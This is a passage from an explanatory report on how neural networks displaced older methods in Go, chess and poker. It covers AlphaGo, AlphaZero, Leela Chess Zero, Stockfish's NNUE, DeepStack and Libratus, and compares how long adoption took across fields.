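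The first produced a *policy network*, which gives every legal move a probability. It had 13 layers and learned from KGS games between strong amateurs. If s is a position, a the move the human played and σ the network's weights, each training step changes the weights in the direction

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

which makes the human's move more probable. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of moves. It reached that figure by averaging its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5% of games against a smaller version that predicted 55.4% of moves in under five milliseconds. The slower network cost the search more in positions examined than it gained in accuracy.

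In the second stage, a copy of the policy network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. If the outcome z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, every move in the game changes the copy's weights ρ by

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

A win makes all of the winner's moves more probable, including the bad ones, but this evens out over 1.28 million games because bad moves appear more often in losses. This stage of training took one day on 50 GPUs. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts a move, compared with 11% for the 2014 network.

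The third stage trained a *value network*, which takes a position and estimates the game's result as a number between −1 and +1. When trained on human games, the network memorised who had won each one, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training set. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

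### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's search follows the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search, with the networks supplying better information. For each move a from a position, the tree stores its probability P from the policy network, the number of visits N, and the average result Q of those visits. The program goes down the tree by picking the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ_b N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

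where the sum counts the visits to all moves b from that position. The term after Q is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. DeepMind set c to 5 for the match against Fan Hui.

With invented numbers, suppose the program has made 100 visits, spread over three moves. The other legal moves have tiny probabilities.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
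|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

B has the highest total, so the next visit goes to B and continues down the tree to a new position. AlphaGo judges that position in two ways and averages them:

V = ½ · v + ½ · z

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast rollout. If v is +0.30 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.35. B's average falls to −0.01 and its visits rise to 26, which lowers its total to 0.54. A is now ahead at 0.55 and gets the next visit. C can still be chosen despite its low probability, and a run of good results would bring it more visits. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because one lucky result can distort an average.

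The probabilities P came from the original policy network, although the copy trained by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose among a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore, whereas the copy had learned to favor a single move.

In one informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's search predicted how he would reply to its move. Fan played a different move, but said in later commentary that the predicted one was better.

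DeepMind also removed parts of AlphaGo to measure what each contributed. It rated the resulting versions on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version, on one machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
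| Rollouts alone | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |
| Zen, for comparison | 1,888 |

Adding a policy network to an ordinary rollout search raised its rating by almost 1,000 Elo points, well past Crazy Stone's. Adding the value network, the newer idea, raised it by another 474. AlphaGo also beat all earlier programs without any rollouts, so programs no longer needed the random games the field had relied on for nearly a decade.

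### The matches and the forecasts

In DeepMind's own tournament, at five seconds a move, AlphaGo on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. When it gave the three strongest of these programs four free moves at the start of each game, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version in 77% of their games.

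The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits. DeepMind kept the match secret until late January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper.

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. It ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed because of speech recognition.

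Silver and colleagues write that experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. DeepMind had an interest in stressing how far off a win had seemed, but other evidence supports the claim. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, recall that most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon. The Go program Zen was also improving slowly. It needed a four-stone handicap against a former champion in 2012 and three stones in 2016, and at that rate it would have reached equal terms in about 2028. That trend rests on two games, but forecasters could see progress of this kind.

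By January 2016 specialists had enough evidence to change their minds, because AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games and beaten a professional, Fan Hui. Tuning could not explain either result. This decisive evidence came 13 months after the first competitive result. The Seoul match reached a far larger audience and removed the objection that Fan Hui was not among the world's best players.

### Facebook, Zen, Crazy Stone and Tencent

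Facebook started work on its Go program, Darkforest, before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began the project in May 2015, five months after the two move-prediction papers. Darkforest was playing the public on KGS by 31 August.

Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a 12-layer network for about two weeks on four GPUs in a single machine. They trained it to predict the next three moves instead of one, which gave it more feedback from each position. Its accuracy was only two percentage points higher than that of Maddison's network, but it won 72.6% of games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11.0% for Maddison's. The network alone held a rank of 3 dan on KGS. With Monte Carlo search added,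 it reached 5 dan, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone, and came third in the January 2016 KGS tournament.

Darkforest had no value network, and the older programs could still compete with it. At the 2016 UEC Cup, a Japanese contest for Go programs, Darkforest came second to Zen, which probably still relied on conventional search.

Commercial programs adopted deep networks over the following year. A deep-learning edition of Crazy Stone came out in 2016. In November 2016 a version of Zen with deep networks won one game out of three against Cho Chikun, another former champion, with no head start. Eight months earlier, Zen had needed a three-stone head start. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto added a network to his program Leela in February 2017, and Fine Art, a new program from the Chinese company Tencent, won the UEC Cup that March. In August 2017 Leela finished only eighth at an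 international tournament for Go programs, which suggests that most of the leading entrants had networks by then. Deep networks therefore became the norm among leading programs between late 2016 and mid-2017, about a year after the decisive result.

| Step | Date | Months after the *Nature* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Darkforest plays in public | August 2015 | 5 before |
| Zen with deep networks plays Cho Chikun | November 2016 | 10 |
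| Leela with a network | February 2017 | 13 |
| Fine Art wins the UEC Cup | March 2017 | 14 |

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind was extending its lead over its rivals. Around the turn of 2017, a version of AlphaGo called Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. That October, DeepMind described a program that had learned without any human games.

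Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played itself. A single network gives both the move probabilities p and the estimated result v. At each move the program runs a tree search guided by that network. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, because it looks ahead. The share of visits each move received becomes a set of improved probabilities π, and the game's winner supplies z. Training then lowers

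(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result. The sum pulls its initial move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets. Rollouts disappeared, as did all hand-designed inputs except the positions of the stones and the rules.

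After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to none. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat an earlier version called Master by 89 games to 11. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train.

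| Version | Hardware while playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | One move probability per position | 3,055 |

As the last row shows, AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead, was almost as strong as the AlphaGo version that had searched with 176 GPUs two years before. Part of this progress came from residual connections, which vision researchers had introduced in 2015 and which added more than 600 Elo points in DeepMind's tests. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the fall in the program's power consumption to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms.

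DeepMind soon applied the same procedure to chess and the Japanese game shogi, under the name AlphaZero.

### What small teams could copy

The computing needed to copy AlphaGo depended on which part a team wanted to reproduce. The table lists the computing used for training. A TPU and GPUs from different years do different amounts of work per day, so only large differences in the table are meaningful.

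| Program | Training hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey's network, 2014 | 1 GPU for 4 days | 4 GPU-days |
| Darkforest, 2015 | 4 GPUs for about 2 weeks | 56 GPU-days |
| AlphaGo's policy and value networks, 2015 | 50 GPUs for about 4 weeks | 1,450 GPU-days, plus 30 million self-play games |
| AlphaZero's Go run, 2017 | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 15,000 TPU-days |
| Facebook's ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for about 2 weeks | 27,000 GPU-days |
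| KataGo, 2019 | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | 513 GPU-days |

A university group could build a policy network and join it to an existing tree search, and two Facebook researchers built such a program in months. The value network was a greater obstacle to replicating the original AlphaGo than the supply of expert games, since training it needed tens of millions of games from a strong program. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that replication attempts stalled because few people could obtain enough expert games. That seems doubtful, since the Edinburgh, Toronto and Facebook teams all used game records from KGS or a collection that anyone could buy.

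AlphaGo Zero removed the need for human games but required much more computing, so hobbyists shared the work. Before the end of 2017, Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open version of AlphaGo Zero. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), its supporters donated time on their own GPUs. For years, their computers played games and sent them to a central server, which trained each new network.

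Facebook had the computing power to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, write that the company began this work early in 2018, and on 2 May it released the code and a trained network. The program had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) says that most researchers did not have access to this much computing power, and that its own training run took nine days on 2,000 GPUs. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives 13 to 14 days, which is the figure used to calculate the total in the table. Tencent also released a program based on AlphaGo Zero's design, PhoenixGo, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that its trained network is available too.

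David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then cut the computation needed by a factor of about 50. His program, KataGo, became stronger than Facebook's after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Some of the saving came from varying how deeply the program searched. Each game gives the value part of the network only one result to learn from, so that part learns best from many quick games. The policy part learns only when the search is deep enough to improve on the network's guess. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its moves, trained the policy only on those, and searched briefly on the rest.

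Training the network to predict who would own each point at the end of the game also made learning more efficient. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the result alone shows only that something went wrong somewhere on the board, while the ownership map shows where. Wu also found that adding some Go-specific facts as inputs helped considerably, even though AlphaGo Zero had succeeded without them.

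Small teams could therefore match the big laboratories' 2017 results by 2019, helped by published methods and open code. Wu writes that several people had trained programs from scratch to strong amateur level in a few days on a single GPU. Training the strongest programs still took far more computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, nearly 30 times the original run.

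### Professional players

A Go program has no customers as a translation service does, so the nearest thing to deployment is its use by professional players. The earliest case was Fan Hui, who is a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper. Other professionals could study AlphaGo's published games from 2016 but could not try positions on the program, because DeepMind never released it. In December 2017 DeepMind published a teaching tool with Master's estimates of the winning chances in 6,000 openings.

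Players could not run a superhuman program themselves until open versions arrived. Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, a little over two years after the Lee Sedol match. It later offered a Windows version as a training aid, together with an analysis of 87,000 professional games from the past 300 years. Facebook (2019) also describes an exhibition at the U.S. Go Congress in which pairs of one person and one copy of the program played each other. It is less clear how many professionals trained with such programs, and how soon they did so.

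*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. The calculation covered about 10,000 possible patterns of play for each decision, or 58 billion in total.

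Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more strongly associated with better decisions than in the past. Shin, in *Unleashing human potential*, takes this as a sign that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies.

A player could achieve some of this gain by memorising a program's recommended opening moves, and the study would count that as improvement because it used another program to judge play. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain comes from deeper understanding. But copying still changes how people play, and the change matches what AlphaGo Zero did in training, when it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals use, played some of them often, and then dropped them for variations that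 no professional had known.

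## Chess, shogi and poker: where older methods held on

Go programs were far below professional level when deep networks arrived, but chess programs had been stronger than the best human players for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its successors kept improving for two decades, so a neural network had to beat programs that were already superhuman. The leading chess program, Stockfish, did not adopt one until August 2020, 32 months after DeepMind's AlphaZero had beaten it. In poker, a program with no neural network beat top specialists in January 2017.

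### Alpha-beta search

A traditional chess program judges positions with an evaluation function that people wrote by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one in Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading contest for chess programs. It turns a position s into a list of measurements φ(s), such as the pieces each side has, how freely they can move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each measurement has a weight, and the evaluation is the weighted sum

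v(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(s)

Experts chose the measurements, and a mixture of manual and automatic tuning set the weights. The formula is reliable only in quiet positions, so the program plays out any pending captures before applying it.

Alpha-beta search uses these evaluations to choose a move, on the assumption that both players will pick their best options. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White ahead by 0.3 pawns. If the program then finds a reply to the second move that leaves White 0.5 pawns behind, it can skip Black's other replies to that move, because the second move is already known to be worse for White than the first. This lets the program look much further ahead in the same time. It saves the most time when the program tries the strongest moves first, so programmers devised many rules for guessing which those are.

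Researchers had put neural networks into programs of this kind before. DeepChess, from 2016, learned to compare positions from human games and reached strong grandmaster level, well below the best programs. The networks were too slow: AlphaZero, running a deep network on specialized chips, examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. GPUs are also efficient only when they process many positions at once, whereas alpha-beta search needs the score of one position to decide whether to look at the next.

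Silver and colleagues also suggest that when a network badly misjudges a position, alpha-beta search tends to carry the error back to the current move, because it always picks the highest or lowest score. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so errors partly cancel out. Stockfish later combined alpha-beta search with a fast network very successfully, which suggests that speed was a bigger obstacle than these errors.

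### AlphaZero

AlphaZero used the same self-play training and Monte Carlo search as AlphaGo Zero, with a few changes. Chess games can end in draws, so the network predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning. A reflected chess position is not equivalent to the original, so DeepMind could no longer turn each position into eight training examples. The convolutional design also suited chess less well than Go, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and each small filter covers only nearby squares.

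AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, with 800 steps of search before each move. Another 64 TPUs adjusted the network's weights according to the 2017 paper, or 16 according to its final version. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, an amount of computing that would have taken a single TPU more than two years.

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses.

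Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in comments that appear in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending more time on critical decisions. The Stockfish version was a year old, ran on more processor threads than its developers had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions and called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", since AlphaZero ran on chips that nobody could buy.

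DeepMind changed most of these conditions for a second match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in December 2018. The Elo leads in the table are calculated as 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is AlphaZero's share of the points and a draw counts as half a point.

| | 2017 paper | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
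| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for stored positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | About 100 | About 50 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. Some of the change may have come from the longer thinking time, since stronger play produces more draws. AlphaZero still won clearly. It also beat the newest version of Stockfish available in January 2018 and a version with a strong library of opening moves. According to Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish came out ahead only with 30 times as much thinking time as AlphaZero.

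According to the 2018 paper, AlphaZero played on four TPUs, each about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. But DeepMind ran the matches itself and never released the program, so outsiders could not repeat them. By the standard used for the other fields, the first competitive result in chess came in December 2017 and the decisive one in December 2018, by which time DeepMind had met the main objections.

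### Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017 Romstad thought only a large network of volunteers' computers might let hobbyists train a program like AlphaZero. A month later Gary Linscott, another Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero, which adapted the code of the Go program Leela Zero and relied on volunteers' computers in the same way.

In April 2018 Leela entered the lowest division of the TCEC and won only one of its 28 games, when its opponent crashed. It improved quickly and reached the final against Stockfish two seasons later. In February 2019 it won the TCEC's knockout cup, its first major title, and in April it became the first neural-network program to win Chess.com's computer championship. It won the main TCEC title in May 2019, 17 months after AlphaZero's first match.

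| TCEC final | Leela's points | Stockfish's points |
|---|---|---|
| Season 14, begun in 2018 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Season 15, 2019 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Season 17, 2020 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Season 18, 2020 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Season 19, 2020, after Stockfish adopted a network | 45.5 | 54.5 |

In the TCEC season that began in July 2019, half the programs in the top division used neural networks, but Stockfish won without one. Programs with and without neural networks were about equally strong for almost two years, which never happened in Go. Chess, unlike Go, already had good hand-written rules for judging positions, so a network had less to add.

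### NNUE

The shogi programmer Yu Nasu found a way to use a neural network without giving up alpha-beta search. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018), written for that year's computer shogi championship, proposed a small network that ran on an ordinary processor as fast as the weighted sums most shogi programs used. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" and is usually written backwards as NNUE. In 2019 YaneuraOu, a shogi program that used the method, won the world computer championship.

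The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts about a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on f6". Most of the arithmetic is in the first layer, where each fact i that is true adds its own list of weights, wᵢ, to a running total z:

z = Σᵢ wᵢ, over all the facts that are true

When the knight moves from f6 to d5, one fact stops being true and another becomes true, so the program only has to calculate

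z_new = z_old − w(knight on f6) + w(knight on d5)

A chess game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings, so this replaces a sum of up to 30 lists with one subtraction and one addition. A capture takes one more subtraction. When a king moves, all the facts about that king change, so the program has to add up the lists again. Most moves are not king moves, though. The remaining layers are small enough to calculate from scratch every time.

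Stockfish's developers trained the network on millions of positions to predict the score that Stockfish would reach after a moderately deep search. *Chess AI* (2021) describes the network as a multiplier of search depth because a single evaluation captures some of what the old program could find only by searching several moves ahead. The network made Stockfish about half as fast, but the program could still examine more than 50 million positions a second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

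Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a neural-network evaluation, on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 very fast games against the hand-written evaluation, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of 92.8 Elo points, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. In a test with more processor threads and twice the thinking time, the lead was 89.5 points. According to the release notes for Stockfish 14, the program had gained about 80 points a year since 2016, including the gain from the network. The network therefore added little more than a year of the usual improvement.

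Stockfish kept its search, much as hybrid speech recognisers had kept the hidden Markov model when a network replaced the Gaussian mixtures. The old evaluation remained in the code for another three years. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The documentation dates the removal to August 2023, but Soszynski, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, dates its removal from the development version to 11 July. The first official release without the old evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

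| Step | Date | Months after AlphaZero's first match |
|---|---|---|
| Nasu proposes NNUE for shogi | April 2018 | 4 |
| Leela wins its first major title | February 2019 | 14 |
| Leela wins the main TCEC title | May 2019 | 17 |
| Stockfish adds NNUE | August 2020 | 32 |
| Stockfish 16.1 drops the hand-written evaluation | February 2024 | 74 |

Nasu published the method more than two years before Stockfish used it, and it needed no special hardware. Part of the delay was therefore the time the idea took to spread from shogi to chess.

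Since 2020 Stockfish has beaten Leela in every TCEC final between them, but it now depends on Leela for training. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, used a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions of training positions. The large network can be slow, because Stockfish's small network learns to approximate its scores at the speed that alpha-beta search needs.

### Poker

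Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a position has no single value that a program can look up or learn. The value of a hand depends on what the opponent probably holds, which depends on how both players have bet so far. Researchers concentrated on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares five public ones and can bet any amount up to a fixed total. The game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers try to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

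The standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation, has a program play against itself and record how much better each action would have done than its usual mixture of actions. If σ(b) is the probability of choosing action b and v(b) is what b would have earned, the regret R for an action a changes by

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − Σ_b σ(b) · v(b)

Suppose the program folds half the time and calls half the time, and folding would have earned −1 and calling +3. The average result is +1, so the regret for calling rises by 2 and the regret for folding falls by 2. The program then calls more often in that situation. Averaged over many games, its strategy approaches an equilibrium.

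The full game was too large for this, so programs solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. In 2015 one such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizeable.

Two groups found ways around the simplification at almost the same time. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program from the University of Alberta and universities in Prague that calculates a new strategy each time it acts. It stores only how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given its own play, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It then looks a few actions ahead for a strategy that keeps the opponent from doing better than those amounts. Beyond that point, a neural network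 with seven hidden layers of 500 units estimates what every hand is worth to each player. The team trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth public card. They used it to help solve a million situations after the third card, then trained a second network on those solutions.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, used no neural network. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it computed a strategy for a simplified game in advance and followed it closely in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solved a much more detailed version of the rest of the hand during play, ensuring that the opponent could not gain from the switch in strategy, whatever cards they held. Each night, it calculated responses to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most that day among those its prepared strategy covered poorly.

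| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Match | November to December 2016 | January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 4 specialists in the two-player game |
| Hands played | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Margin, thousandths of a big blind per hand | 492 | 147 |
| Hardware while playing | One GPU | The Bridges supercomputer |

DeepStack won by more than Libratus, but against weaker opposition. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown it could beat the best earlier programs. Libratus had beaten the strongest of those by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Only 11 of DeepStack's opponents finished the 3,000 hands requested of them. Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program designed to find weaknesses, and DeepStack won. The same program beat leading programs that relied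 on a simplified version of the game by more than 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Moravčík and colleagues did not test Libratus this way.

DeepStack was the first competitive neural poker program, in December 2016, but Libratus was arguably the one that settled the contest with human players. DeepStack's network greatly reduced the computing needed during play, to less than five seconds per decision on a single graphics card.

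In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, again without a neural network, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It combined a strategy prepared by self-play with a limited search during the game. In 2020 Facebook's ReBeL trained its networks through self-play and search, as AlphaZero had, though its search still used counterfactual regret minimisation. It beat Dong Kim, one of the four specialists who had lost to Libratus.

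## What set the speed in each field

Google had a neural translation product running one month after the decisive contest result in translation, while Stockfish took 20 months to adopt a neural network after the decisive result in chess. Comparing the dates in each field shows which stage took longest.

### The dates side by side

| Field | First competitive result | Decisive result | Majority date | First deployment | Full replacement |
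|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | December 2009 | August 2011 | 2012 or early 2013 | June 2012 | Gaussian mixtures: 2015 or later; hidden Markov models: 2020s |
| Image classification | January 2011 | October 2012 | Late 2013 | May 2013 | Unknown |
| Translation | September 2015 | August 2016 | September 2017 | May 2015 (Baidu); September 2016 (Google) | Late 2017 or 2018 (Google) |
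| Go | December 2014 | January 2016 | Late 2016 to mid-2017 | 2016 (Crazy Stone); May 2018 (ELF OpenGo) | Unknown |
| Chess | December 2017 | December 2018 | Unknown | August 2020 (Stockfish) | February 2024 (Stockfish) |
| Diabetic eye screening | Unknown | End of 2016 | 2016, for medical imaging as a whole | April 2018 | Not reached |

Some of the gaps in the table have simple explanations. Searching personal photos by their contents was new in 2013, so Google had no older product to retire. Go programs kept their tree search, and nobody recorded when the last of them adopted a neural network. The majority dates are the least reliable. Only the ImageNet date comes from a count of entries, and the others rely on participants' impressions or tournament results.

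Sources disagree on when Microsoft first put deep learning into its commercial speech products. Peter Lee, a co-head of Microsoft Research, gave the year as 2011, according to *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016). That date would shorten the speech lag by six months or more. But in June 2012 Microsoft described its MAVIS update as the first deep-network recogniser in any commercial product, and an announcement from the time is better evidence than a recollection four years later.

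### Three parts of the lag

Call the first competitive result C, the decisive result D, the majority date M and the first deployment P. The time from C to P then divides exactly into three parts:

P − C = (D − C) + (M − D) + (P − M)

D − C is the time researchers needed to turn a promising method into one that clearly won. M − D is the time the rest of the field took to switch. P − M is the time between most researchers switching and the method appearing in a product, and it is negative if the product came first.

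For speech, December 2009 to August 2011 is 20 months, and August 2011 to December 2012, taken as the majority date, is another 16. The first product came in June 2012, six months before the majority date, so the total from December 2009 to the first product is 20 + 16 − 6 = 30 months. The other rows use November 2013, September 2017 and February 2017 as majority dates. They count Google's launch as the first deployment in translation and ELF OpenGo's release as the first in Go.

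| Field | Making the method win | Researchers switching | Products, relative to researchers | Total, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 20 | 16 | −6 | 30 |
| Image classification | 21 | 13 | −6 | 28 |
| Translation | 11 | 13 | −12 | 12 |
| Go | 13 | 13 | +15 | 41 |

An error in a majority date moves months between the second and third parts without changing the total. The choice of product has a much larger effect. If Baidu's service counts as the first deployment, the total for translation is −4 months, because Baidu launched before any neural system had done well at WMT. If Crazy Stone's 2016 edition counts as the first deployment, the total for Go falls from 41 months to between 13 and 24.

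Researchers switched in 13 to 16 months in all four fields. These times are similar partly because ImageNet and WMT each took place once a year, so counting entries could not reveal a switch faster than about 12 months. In both contests, nearly everyone changed method at the first opportunity after the decisive result, and many laboratories had probably decided to switch well before then.

Three of the four products arrived before most researchers had switched, although industry is usually thought to follow universities. Google released its Android speech recogniser to the public in August 2012. Its engineers were due to present the research behind it, Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, at a conference a month later.

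Products can also keep improving after they first deploy a new method. The Android launch cut errors by a little over 20%. According to Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, Google's speech error rate then fell from 23% to 8% in the two years to May 2015, a 65% cut. If the two figures measure similar speech, users got most of the benefit after the switch.

The split leaves out the longest wait, which came before the first competitive result. Programmable graphics chips arrived with Nvidia's CUDA in 2007. The decisive result came about four years later in speech, five in image classification, and about nine in both translation and Go. These waits differ by up to five years, while the times researchers took to switch differ by up to three months. The fields therefore differed mostly in how long it took to find a method that worked.

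Each field needed different things before deep learning could replace rival methods. Speech groups already had the labels and the decoder they needed, while vision groups got ImageNet in 2009, translation groups got attention in 2014, and Go researchers got a value network in 2015. Progress may also have been slow because few people were working on the problem. Hardly anyone tried to translate with a single network between 1997 and 2013, so nobody knows how soon a larger effort would have succeeded.

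### Five switches inside Google

Comparing fields is difficult because their researchers had different budgets, computers and staff. The comparison is cleaner within Google, where all teams could use the same computers and consult the same specialists.

| Google service | Switch to a deep network | Months after Android speech |
|---|---|---|
| Android speech recognition | August 2012 | 0 |
| Photo search | May 2013 | 9 |
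| Voicemail transcription | Summer 2015 | About 35 |
| Search ranking | 2015 | 29 to 40 |
| Translation, first language pair | September 2016 | 49 |

The five switches happened over four years, so access to hardware and expertise alone cannot have set the pace. Translation did not switch until a method was accurate and fast enough. The voicemail delay is harder to justify, because the method had been running in the same company's phones for three years. Beaufays describes what had to be rebuilt, including the punctuation. The old system placed full stops by hand-written rules, which split "I got the message you left me" into two sentences, and the team trained a network to place them instead.

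Google's search ranking team hesitated to use a neural network because it wanted to understand why the system made each mistake, according to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, notes on a 2016 talk by one of Google's most senior engineers. Google built debugging tools, made the model easier to interpret, and launched RankBrain in 2015. It became the third most important of the hundreds of signals that decide the order of results. Dean also pointed out that search queries and documents change every day while speech sounds hardly change, so a ranking network, unlike a speech network, needs frequent retraining.

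Google's researchers did not work in a separate division. The Google Brain team, which began in 2011, first worked with a few product groups, and others approached it after hearing about its results. The dates when Google's first few products adopted deep learning therefore reflect which groups Brain happened to work with first, rather than adoption across the company.

### Whether the network fitted the old system

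Deep learning did not spread faster in speech recognition and Go, where it replaced one part of a working system, than in image classification and translation, where it replaced the whole system. Partial replacement should be faster, because engineers risk less and can reuse more. But researchers took 16 months to switch in speech recognition and 13 months in each of the other three fields. The time from the decisive result to a product was 10 months in speech recognition and 28 in Go, compared with 7 in image classification and 1 in translation.

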